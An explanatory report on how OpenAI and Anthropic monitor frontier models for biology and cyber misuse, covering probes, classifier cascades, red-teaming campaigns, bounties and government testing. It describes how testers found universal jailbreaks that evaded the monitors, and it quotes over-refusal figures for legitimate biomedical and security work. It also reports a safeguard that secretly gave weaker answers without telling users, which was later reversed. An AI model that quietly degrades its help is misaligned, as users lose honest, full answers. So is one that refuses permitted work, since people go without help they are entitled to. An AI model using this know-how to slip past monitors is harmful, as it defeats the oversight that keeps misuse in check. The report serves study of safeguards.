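- Participants on a platform run by Gray Swan, a security company, made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports. OpenAI sorted these into six types and reviewed ten examples of each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two turned out to be harmless answers that the grading had counted as harmful.
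- FAR.AI spent 80 hours on the API and found one possible way past every layer, but it made the model's answers substantially worse.

The Gray Swan result is 58 out of 58 harmful answers, but these came from only six types of jailbreak. That makes it much weaker evidence than if each answer had come from a different type.

OpenAI later decided that GPT-5 had not needed safeguards at this level. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the main reason was a randomised trial of novices in a physical laboratory. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2% completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. OpenAI still treats its later, more capable releases as High in biology.

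### The extension to cybersecurity

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution, according to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI reused the design of its biology monitor, changing the first tier's topic to cybersecurity and giving the second tier a new taxonomy. The taxonomy's categories are low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use (such as complex exploitation techniques or large-scale scanning) and harmful actions against other people's systems, such as stealing data.

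OpenAI could not block everything above the first category, because penetration testers and other defenders need high-risk dual-use help every day. Logged-in users got this help by default, but frequent users had to verify their identity to keep it. The system sent some high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills, instead of blocking it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* gives no flag rate, but the company expected the measures to affect a very small portion of traffic. Flags also counted towards each account's risk record, which could lead to expert review.

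To test the safety reasoner more fairly, OpenAI had red-teamers attack it on earlier models with blocking switched on. In one campaign, they looked for a single method that would get prohibited answers to all six test prompts. They found six such universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours, along with 14 that worked on at least four of the prompts. In the other campaign, they spent 2,151 hours looking for prohibited content that the reasoner failed to flag, and experts confirmed 132 of their 279 reports. OpenAI concluded that the reasoner still needed hardening, but released the model because the reasoner was not its only safeguard.

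The first campaign averaged about 229 hours per universal jailbreak. That figure is a poor guide to how long a skilled attacker would need, because OpenAI noticed that the better groups succeeded faster, while the weaker ones spent more time and found nothing.

OpenAI stopped handing flagged cybersecurity requests to a weaker model in March 2026 with GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model with these cybersecurity safeguards. Some business customers have agreements under which OpenAI keeps no record of their conversations, which makes it hard to investigate an account afterwards. For these customers, the system blocked individual high-risk messages unless the user had joined the trusted access programme. For other users, OpenAI relied on monitoring and later action against malicious accounts.

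With GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI tightened its policy again. For anyone outside the trusted access programme, the monitors now also restrict help with chaining several software flaws into one attack, and large-scale searches for flaws by AI agents. OpenAI therefore relied more on the monitors, while the model's own training had become slightly less reliable on one test. On difficult cybersecurity prompts from real traffic, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 followed the policy 92.8% of the time, compared with 96.4% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, although the two scored about the same on synthetic prompts.

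The GPT-5.5 results for the monitors themselves are only qualitative. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that experts who kept trying could get the model to give prohibited biology answers, but that the safety reasoner identified the most serious jailbreaks. In both biology and cybersecurity, the final configuration blocked every high-severity jailbreak that OpenAI had verified in its red-teaming campaigns. This does not show how many attacks OpenAI missed.

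### What the government testers found

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested these safeguards before release. OpenAI has reported much more about UK AISI's results than about CAISI's.

For the biology tests, OpenAI gave UK AISI the text of the content policy and let it read the monitor's reasoning, advantages that an ordinary attacker lacks. Over four rounds of testing and repair, UK AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched all of them. On GPT-5, UK AISI found one jailbreak that evaded every layer. OpenAI was still patching it when the model was released, and argued that anyone developing such an attack would have triggered many flags and eventually a ban. This is plausible if the attacker experiments on a single account, but less so if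 they keep opening new accounts.

The cybersecurity safeguards took less time to jailbreak than OpenAI's own red-teaming suggested they would. On GPT-5.3-Codex, UK AISI took about 10 hours to develop a jailbreak that got prohibited answers to 77.8% of the test requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. On GPT-5.5, experts took six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but UK AISI couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem.

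CAISI also took part in safeguard testing for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, but OpenAI did not report separate findings from CAISI. For GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes only CAISI's tests of what the models could do.

### The biology bounties

OpenAI has also paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks in biology after release. It announced the first three programmes on these terms:

| Model | Challenge | Top prize | Applications opened |
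|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Answers to ten questions with one prompt | $25,000 | July 17, 2025 |
| GPT-5 | Answers to ten questions with one prompt, without triggering moderation | $25,000 | August 25, 2025 |
| GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app only | Answers to five questions with one prompt, without triggering moderation | $25,000 | April 23, 2026 |

Only the first person or team to succeed could win the top prize. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several different prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) lists only smaller awards for partial success, at OpenAI's discretion. Starting with the GPT-5 bounty, a prompt that jailbreaks the model but triggers a monitor does not count, which makes the bounty a more direct test of the monitors.

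OpenAI limited the programmes to red-teamers it already trusted and applicants it selected for their experience in AI red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. A non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer and finding in the first two programmes.

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top prize to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-5.6. Testing of GPT-5.5 was to end on July 27. Participants still had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and in its announcement OpenAI did not say how many people had taken part, how long they had spent or whether anyone had won. Without figures like those Anthropic publishes for its bounties, OpenAI's programmes give the public no evidence of how hard the biology monitor is to beat.

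## OpenAI's activation classifiers on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI added probes, which it calls activation classifiers, to the monitors on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. When a probe detects a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether it is harmful. OpenAI kept this design in September for GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. On difficult test cases, the GPT-5.6 monitors caught 94.8% of high-risk biology content and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity content. However, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing. Four private firms later found no qualifying jailbreak on Astra. Much of that improvement probably comes from Astra's own training, because Astra refuses harmful requests far more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol.

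### How the pause works

GPT-5.6 has three versions. Sol is the most capable, Terra costs less, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI treats all three as High in both biology and cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI first offered them only to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request. It made them generally available on July 9.

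OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how the new system handles an answer:

1. The probes monitor the model's activations as it generates the answer.
2. If the activations suggest that harmful content may be coming, the system stops sending text to the user.
3. A separate check determines whether the content really is harmful.
4. If it is, the system blocks the answer. Otherwise, the text starts flowing again.

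The separate check is probably the safety reasoner, the second tier of OpenAI's older two-tier monitor, because concerning conversations go to it.

A false alarm from the probe disrupts the user much less here than in Anthropic's first classifiers, where one high score ended the answer for good. If, hypothetically, the probe wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers and a three-second check cleared 99% of those flags, one harmless answer in 100 would be paused for three seconds and one in 10,000 would be lost. The pause also gives a slow monitor time to check the answer before the user has read the dangerous part.

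In Anthropic's cascade, the probe's score makes up slightly more than half of the final score. In OpenAI's design, the second check alone appears to determine the outcome. It can correct the probe's mistakes regardless of the probe's confidence, but an attacker who fools the second check gets through even if the probe flagged the attack.

OpenAI trains and tunes the probes separately for each model. A probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations, and activations in the same positions in another model represent something else. GPT-6 Astra came out eight weeks after GPT-5.6, so OpenAI has to repeat this work often.

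The pause applies only to "higher risk use cases", which OpenAI does not define. GPT-5.6 Luna has no activation classifiers, because OpenAI matched the safeguards to each model's capabilities. The smaller GPT-6 models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, have the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 namesakes, so GPT-6 Luna presumably has no activation classifiers either.

### Probes in the topical screening

The two-tier monitor still scans all conversations on every version. On Sol and Terra, OpenAI also added probes to the first tier, which detects content about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The probes run alongside an updated version of the older topical classifier, and a flag from either sends the content to the safety reasoner.

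Two classifiers miss less than one. If their errors are independent, their combined recall is

r = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the recalls of the two classifiers. The older biology classifier had a recall of 96.0% in 2025. If a topical probe had a recall of 90%, which is only an assumption, the two together would catch 1 − 0.04 × 0.10 = 99.6%. The gain would be smaller if both tended to miss the same content, and false alarms from either classifier add to the reasoner's work.

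OpenAI does not explain why it added probes to this tier. A likely reason is that a text-only classifier can miss a request that disguises its subject. The model's activations may still reveal the subject, because the model has to identify it to give a useful answer.

Harmful content on Sol or Terra can therefore reach the safety reasoner in several ways, whereas an exchange that Anthropic's probe misses never reaches a second stage. This makes the reasoner's own mistakes more important, because most of the other monitors only select what it reviews.

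### Recall on difficult cases

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI published its first recall figures for the tiers working together:

| Domain | Prompts | Answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The test set combines borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour too rare to find in traffic. Experts in both fields validated the examples. Like OpenAI's earlier test sets, it is deliberately hard. There is no matching precision or false positive rate.

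The overall figures are higher than those for prompts or answers alone, which suggests that a conversation counts as caught if the system flags either part. If the errors on prompts and answers were independent, the overall recall would be

1 − 0.123 × 0.103 ≈ 98.7% for biology

1 − 0.251 × 0.202 ≈ 94.9% for cybersecurity

The measured values are well below this, so the system tends to miss both the prompt and the answer in the same conversation. In cybersecurity, checking prompts as well as answers raises recall by less than one percentage point. A second check by the same reasoner seems to add little when a case is hard for it to judge.

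The 94.8% for biology is well above the roughly 80% implied by the separate error rates OpenAI published for ChatGPT agent in 2025, but the test sets differ. OpenAI also found that the reasoning monitor performed about as well as the one on GPT-5.5, so any real gain may come from the first tier, which now passes more of the harmful content to the monitor.

OpenAI ran a separate test to prepare for models that could help experts create new biological threats. Red-teamers attempted six tasks that stood in for parts of such a project, and the safeguards caught 93.5% of their key prompts. OpenAI calls this an early result.

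### The tenfold increase in blocked activity

According to OpenAI, the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. They almost certainly do not detect ten times as large a share of attacks. For that to be true, the earlier monitors could have detected at most 10% of attacks, but the safety reasoner on GPT-5.3-Codex flagged 78% of the difficult prompts in its test.

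A more plausible explanation is that OpenAI now blocks activity that it used to allow or only record. On GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, logged-in users could get high-risk dual-use help by default. More attempts at misuse or more false alarms could also have contributed. The tenfold figure would be correct if the old safeguards blocked 100 sessions, 50 of them malicious, and the new ones blocked 1,000, 60 of them malicious, but the new safeguards would then stop only 20% more attacks. The figure also covers all the cyber safeguards on Sol, so it does not measure the effect of the probes.

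OpenAI acknowledges that the stricter safeguards inconvenience harmless users and describes them as a conservative starting point. In ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, people can retry a prompt on a less capable model. That probably solves the problem for a programmer with a routine task, but it is much less useful to a security researcher who chose Sol because weaker models had failed.

OpenAI expected more interruptions to legitimate work with Astra. Before the launch, it warned that the checks might slow, pause or stop such work, including long agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Some of these interruptions come from a different system, which monitors Astra for actions the user did not authorise.

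### Attacks on GPT-5.6's safeguards

OpenAI's main argument about cyber misuse is that a serious operation needs dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each one would soon give up. OpenAI therefore focuses on universal jailbreaks and is less concerned about those that work on a single task.

To find universal jailbreaks, OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches, measured in hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. A single chip would need about 80 years to do this much work. OpenAI then tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of tool calls each:

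| Configuration | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Sol without the jailbreak, blocking off | 83.6% |
| Sol with the jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
| Sol with the jailbreak, initial safeguards on | 10.0% |
| Sol with the jailbreak, after further fixes | 0% |

This is the clearest published evidence of what OpenAI's monitors add to the model's own refusals. The jailbreak barely reduced Sol's capabilities, so without blocking, an attacker could have used nearly all of them. The initial safeguards stopped most of the attack, and the fixes stopped the rest. The 0% result applies only to this jailbreak, and OpenAI designed the fixes with it in mind.

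UK AISI's human testers did better than the automated search. They again had access to the policy and the safety reasoner's chain of thought, and they could also see the classifiers' decisions in real time. They found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked throughout long agent tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits, and appeared not to reduce the model's performance on public benchmarks. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

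These results weaken the argument about long attacks, because the jailbreaks kept working from one step to the next. But they may overstate the danger from outsiders, who would lack the inside information and risk a ban with every failed attempt.

Four private red-teaming firms also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on June 3. They had similar access and looked for attacks that produced prohibited answers to several test requests. OpenAI says it addressed everything they found before launch, but doesn't say how many jailbreaks they found.

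### How often Astra refuses without its monitors

For Astra, OpenAI put more of its effort into training the model to refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model alone resisted a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, with all production monitors switched off:

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk biology | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Severe biology | 10.3% | 98.2% |
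| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The comparison exaggerates the difference because other AI models wrote these prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so Sol was bound to do badly. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model that had played no part in Astra's training, to check that Astra had not just learned to recognise its training examples.

OpenAI also tested its models against attackers that adapt over several turns, where a model passes only if it resists every attempt an attacker makes. Astra did better than earlier models, but a LessWrong review, *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, notes that Astra's results are still far from 100%. The review concludes that a determined attacker will jailbreak Astra, and that OpenAI's real defence is to catch the attacker through monitoring.

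In OpenAI's test without monitors, Astra refused 2.2% of harmless biology questions, compared with 1.1% for Sol.

### Tests of Astra with its safeguards on

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra together with its safeguards. Its BioTIER test contains harmful requests that a model should refuse and benign ones that it should answer. A response counts as a refusal if it is blocked outright or if a panel of AI models judges that it has no real substance.

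| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Requests meant for refusal that the system refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Benign requests that the system allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

The share of harmful requests answered fell from 33.8% to 17.1%, while the share of benign requests refused rose from 1% to 4.7%. Because harmful requests are rare in real traffic, nearly all the additional refusals would affect legitimate users. OpenAI may still accept this because one successful misuse of a dangerous pathogen could do far more harm than thousands of refused questions.

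BioTIER does not show whether the model or a monitor stopped a request. The change from Sol to Astra probably comes mostly from the model. Astra's own refusals improved so much, while OpenAI again rates its reasoning monitor as comparable to the one on GPT-5.5. The 17.1% also does not measure how much dangerous help Astra gives. SecureBio decided which requests the system should refuse, and its criteria may differ from OpenAI's. When SecureBio tested Sol, it noted that the answers it received instead of refusals varied substantially in risk.

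OpenAI's automated red-teaming attacked Astra and its monitors together. The attacking models had access to Astra's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies. One measured part of this work took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. This figure excludes the rest of the work and the computation of the attacking models, which had become more efficient, so it does not show that OpenAI tested Astra less than GPT-5.6.

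Cyber jailbreaks that testers had reported earlier did not produce a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models turn known software flaws into working attacks. Systematic variations on known attacks also failed. But the search for new methods found additional jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added fixes for these and continued to test them.

Four private firms found no qualifying jailbreak. To decide whether an attack qualified, OpenAI first assessed how much policy-violating help it unlocked. If it unlocked any, OpenAI then measured how much the attack weakened the model. For jailbreaks aimed at cyber tasks, it used a small part of ExploitBench for screening and then the full benchmark. An attack could therefore fail to qualify because it unlocked little prohibited help or left the model too weakened to build an exploit. OpenAI does not give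 the cut-offs or the number of hours the firms spent.

The firms could see which part of the safeguards had blocked each attempt, which makes the lack of qualifying findings more impressive. But UK AISI had been the most successful attacker of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's account of Astra's jailbreak testing includes no results from government testers. According to the LessWrong review, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that the company had followed its standard testing process with the US government, which asked for no changes.

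### What happens to flagged accounts

OpenAI also learns about an account from each answer it blocks. When an account reaches a set level of risk in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, OpenAI may examine it with more thorough automated systems and, in some cases, human reviewers. Repeated attempts to chain exploits or get practical laboratory instructions can count against a user, though asking for dual-use help is not necessarily a violation.

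Depending on the product and the level of concern, OpenAI can respond by monitoring the account more closely, blocking more of its requests, inviting the user to apply for trusted access, removing access to the most sensitive capabilities, or suspending or banning the account. Since GPT-5, it has asked API developers for customer identifiers, which let it act against one person without cutting off a developer's whole application.

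With Astra, OpenAI has another option short of banning an account. It trained the model with a second, more conservative refusal boundary, which it can switch on for accounts it considers higher-risk. Under this boundary, Astra refuses most of the dual-use cyber requests it would normally accept. The monitors also process more context for these accounts, which should help them detect an attack that a user has split into harmless-looking pieces.

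Account enforcement can stop people who would keep trying after a blocked answer, but it relies on patterns of behaviour that legitimate specialists also show. OpenAI calls it a coarse tool and acknowledges that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work.

### Trusted Access for defenders and biologists

OpenAI loosens its restrictions for vetted users through two programmes. Trusted Access for Biology Research is open to organisations. After reviewing the institution and the intended use, OpenAI can allow dual-use help that its monitors would otherwise block, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. Trusted Access for Cyber is open to organisations and to individuals who verify their identity. Individual members must turn on additional account security. Neither programme removes monitoring or allows the most dangerous kinds of help.

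The main configuration for vetted defenders is called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's tests of it give an unusually direct measure of what the standard safeguards cost security professionals:

| Share of tasks completed | Sol, standard | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Authorised test attacks | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

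With standard access, Astra completed almost none of these tasks. The Daybreak Blue results show that it could do most of them, so the safeguards must account for nearly all of the difference. The figures do not separate the model's refusals from the monitors' blocks. Daybreak Blue also raised completion to 100% for finding, analysing and patching flaws, which is the work most defenders need.

Even approved users face limits. With Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a broader test of advanced cyber tasks. At first, only a small group of testers had access to Astra's advanced cyber capabilities, so many legitimate defenders had to use the standard version.

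### Tighter limits on GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. It had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites as an example of a model that needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Both GPT-6.2 models are at the Critical level for cybersecurity, while GPT-6 Sol was at the lower High level.

In early tests, both new models were easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded by adjusting the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi considers this only a partial remedy. OpenAI also planned to reduce GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber refusals at launch only for Daybreak Red, a smaller group that needs separate approval.

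OpenAI acknowledges that the stricter default limits hinder some legitimate research on software flaws, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Both models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for cyber tasks that OpenAI permits, although GPT-6.2 Astra is better at hacking. In an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code on the target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

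## Claude Fable 5: broad classifiers with a weaker model as fallback

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with broader classifiers than any of its earlier models had. They cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of being refused. Anthropic set the classifiers to flag many harmless requests, and in one outside study Fable 5 refused 28% of nearly 7,000 biomedical questions. An update in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, but Anthropic has not said how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards in roughly 1,000 hours, but UK AISI made progress towards one within days.

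### How the fallback works

Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which has some of the safeguards lifted and is offered only to vetted users. An earlier model in this class, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic did not release it to the public. From April, only members of Project Glasswing, a group of cyber defenders and companies that run critical software, could use it. Anthropic considered Fable 5 safe for general release because of its new safeguards.

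According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using Claude's answers to train a competing model. The cyber monitor combines a probe and a classifier in a cascade, like the system Anthropic tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long agent tasks because it considers these the main route to large-scale abuse.

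What happens after a flag depends on how the user reaches the model, as Anthropic explains in the system card:

- In the web, desktop and mobile apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app tells the user.
- In the Messages API, the system blocks the request and returns a reason. Developers can turn on automatic fallback, but it is off by default.
- In some other Anthropic interfaces, fallback is always on.

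With fallback, a false alarm costs the user only the difference between the two models' answers. The same difference limits what the safeguard withholds from an attacker, because Opus 4.8 will still help with some cyber tasks. Anthropic's tests of the models without Fable 5's safeguards show that the gap varies greatly from task to task:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known software flaws (CyberGym) | 83.8% | 78.1% |
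| Progress towards working exploits (ExploitBench) | 78% | 40% |
| Complete exploits for the Firefox browser | 88.4% | 8.8% |

Fallback therefore makes it much harder to turn a flaw into an attack, but only slightly harder to reproduce a known flaw. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives attackers no more cyber help than Opus 4.8 does. On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. Fable 5 handled the turns before the flag. In separate tests where a flag ended the attempt, Anthropic found that Fable 5 made no progress.

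Anthropic's early data showed that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. This figure is not comparable with the 0.05% of exchanges that the cascade on Sonnet 4.5 flagged, because a session can contain many exchanges. If every session had 20 exchanges and flags were independent, a 5% rate per session would mean about 0.26% of exchanges were flagged. Long agent tasks offer more chances for a flag. Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for coding agents, triggered a safeguard and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through.

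### The safety margin

According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic designed its classifiers to flag some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls this overblocking a "safety margin".

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 10, and a plainly harmful request scores 7. If the classifier blocks everything above 6, a jailbreak that lowers the request's score by 3 will get it through. Lowering the threshold to 3 stops that jailbreak, but also blocks harmless requests that score between 3 and 6. The lower threshold also limits the damage from a weaker jailbreak, which may unlock only harmless requests that score just above 3.

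After the launch, Anthropic published the four categories that its cyber classifiers are meant to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, stealing data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
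| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, incident response | Allow |

The margin consists mostly of low-risk dual use, with some benign use. Under Anthropic's categories, blocking a penetration tester who has a client's permission does not count as a false positive, even though the work is legitimate. Anthropic says it will block such work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

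Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and blocked almost all biology queries. Otherwise, it would have had to delay the whole model for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifiers. This trade-off was good for programmers who rarely mention biology but bad for biologists. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic's Dianne Penn called the launch settings "deliberately more conservative" and acknowledged that they could divert legitimate scientific and security work.

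### What the classifiers cost legitimate users

Complaints began within hours of the launch. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had diverted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Anthropic later listed incident response as benign, so at least some of these diversions were mistakes by its own standards. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz said that standard cancer terminology set off the safeguards, according to ilsoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after the launch, though Fable 5 soon answered it normally.

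Two outside tests give a better idea of how often this happened. The *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* sent 120 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, the first 15 in each of eight subjects, through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of the 120, while Opus 4.8 answered them all.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
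| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

The overall rate of 36% means little, because it depends on how many biology and chemistry questions the testers chose to include. The results by subject are more useful but imprecise, because each subject had only 15 questions. Chance could explain why the safeguards blocked high-school biology more often than virology, a result the testers emphasise. All four unblocked questions were in virology, but if both subjects were equally likely to trigger a block, all four would fall in the same subject about 10% of the time.

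The testers also describe the biology results as a misfire, but the classifier was probably mostly doing what Anthropic had set it to do, since the company had chosen to divert most biology and chemistry requests. The zero for computer security does not contradict Lee's experience, because exam questions about security concepts are very different from practical forensic work.

In July, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues ran a much larger test for *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026). They sent 6,845 questions from eight benchmarks through the Messages API with no system prompt, and recorded refusals separately from wrong answers.

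| Benchmark | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| RareBench (diagnosing rare diseases) | 1,122 | 99.4% |
| PathVQA (images of diseased tissue) | 171 | 41.5% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedQA (medical licensing questions) | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| MedXpertQA, text (specialist exams) | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA, images | 400 | 8.0% |
| VQA-RAD and SLAKE (radiology images) | 429 | 0% |

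The other six benchmarks account for all 1,945 refusals in the study, so radiology had none. Excluding RareBench, Fable 5 refused about 14.5% of the questions. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 each refused at most 0.4% of the questions on any text benchmark.

The refused questions were often easy. Fable 5 did not correctly answer 258 MedQA questions, and the other three models all answered 215 of these correctly. About 92% of the MedQA questions it refused were about basic science rather than patient care, compared with 45% of those it answered. When Fable 5 answered a MedQA question, it was right 96.6% of the time.

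The researchers attribute the RareBench refusals mainly to the type of disease, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. Fable 5 refused nearly every question, so there was little variation to explain. The researchers report refusal rates from 49% to 99.7% for different parts of the benchmark under the original prompt. These rates imply 1,011 refusals among 1,115 questions, which exactly matches the result of a second run that reworded the questions Fable 5 had already refused. The rates therefore seem to show which questions Fable 5 still refused after they were reworded, not which ones it refused initially.

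Okonkwo and colleagues also report that none of the refused questions reached Opus 4.8. That is the result to expect from the system card, because the Messages API has no automatic fallback unless a developer turns it on, but they present it as a conflict with Anthropic's documentation. Their result does show that, under this default, a medical product built on Fable 5 could return nothing to a user who asked a textbook question.

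These high refusal rates are compatible with Anthropic's figure of less than 5% of sessions, because most people rarely ask about biology. The average can be low even if biologists can hardly use the model.

### The hidden safeguard against AI development

Fable 5 had a fourth new safeguard, which applied to requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. Instead of switching to Opus 4.8, Fable 5 kept answering but gave deliberately weaker help without telling the user. Anthropic described this safeguard in the system card. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

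Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that technical enforcement would stop the people most willing to break those terms.

Many researchers objected to the secrecy as well as the restriction. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling". The objection to secrecy is strong even if one accepts Anthropic's aim. Users who see a fallback notice can rephrase the request, report the error or use another model, but without a notice they may trust a weakened answer. Hidden intervention also makes it nearly impossible for outsiders to measure false positives, and it can corrupt research that uses the model's answers as data.

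Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and changed the safeguard to a visible fallback to an Opus model. It updated the system card on June 11 (Anthropic, 2026). It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. It did not explain why, but a likely reason is that people can now see when they have been flagged and try different wordings, so the classifiers need a wider margin to be equally hard to evade.

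### Red-teaming before the launch

Anthropic said at the launch that an outside bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The system card is more cautious. It reports that by June 5, participants in a public competition that Anthropic ran with Gray Swan had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took on the order of 1,000 hours. They attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. The classifier was the same, but Anthropic had to train a separate probe. Two attacks succeeded, each on just one of the simpler tasks.

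A smaller private competition tested Fable 5 itself. None of its 2,000 submissions succeeded, but Anthropic cautions that vetting requirements and the short duration limited the number of attempts.

If participants found universal jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of one per 300 hours, there would be about a 4% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. Given the bounty's results, it is therefore unlikely that similar participants under the same conditions could find one much faster than that. The results do not show how long more skilled or better-equipped attackers would need.

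UK AISI tested the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards with security experts, using both manual and automated methods. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got answers to individual offensive cyber requests, such as questions about exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they had extended it to agent tasks and could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several malicious steps in a row, but they could not yet get it to complete long tasks reliably. Testing was still under way at launch, and UK AISI warned against using the time taken to compare Fable 5 with other models.

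Bounty participants worked under restrictions that may explain part of the difference. They had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker could return to an earlier point. It completed 5% of a set of short, mostly simple cyber tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7, both with their normal safeguards. This is good evidence that the new classifiers are harder to evade than the old ones, at least for an attacker like this one.

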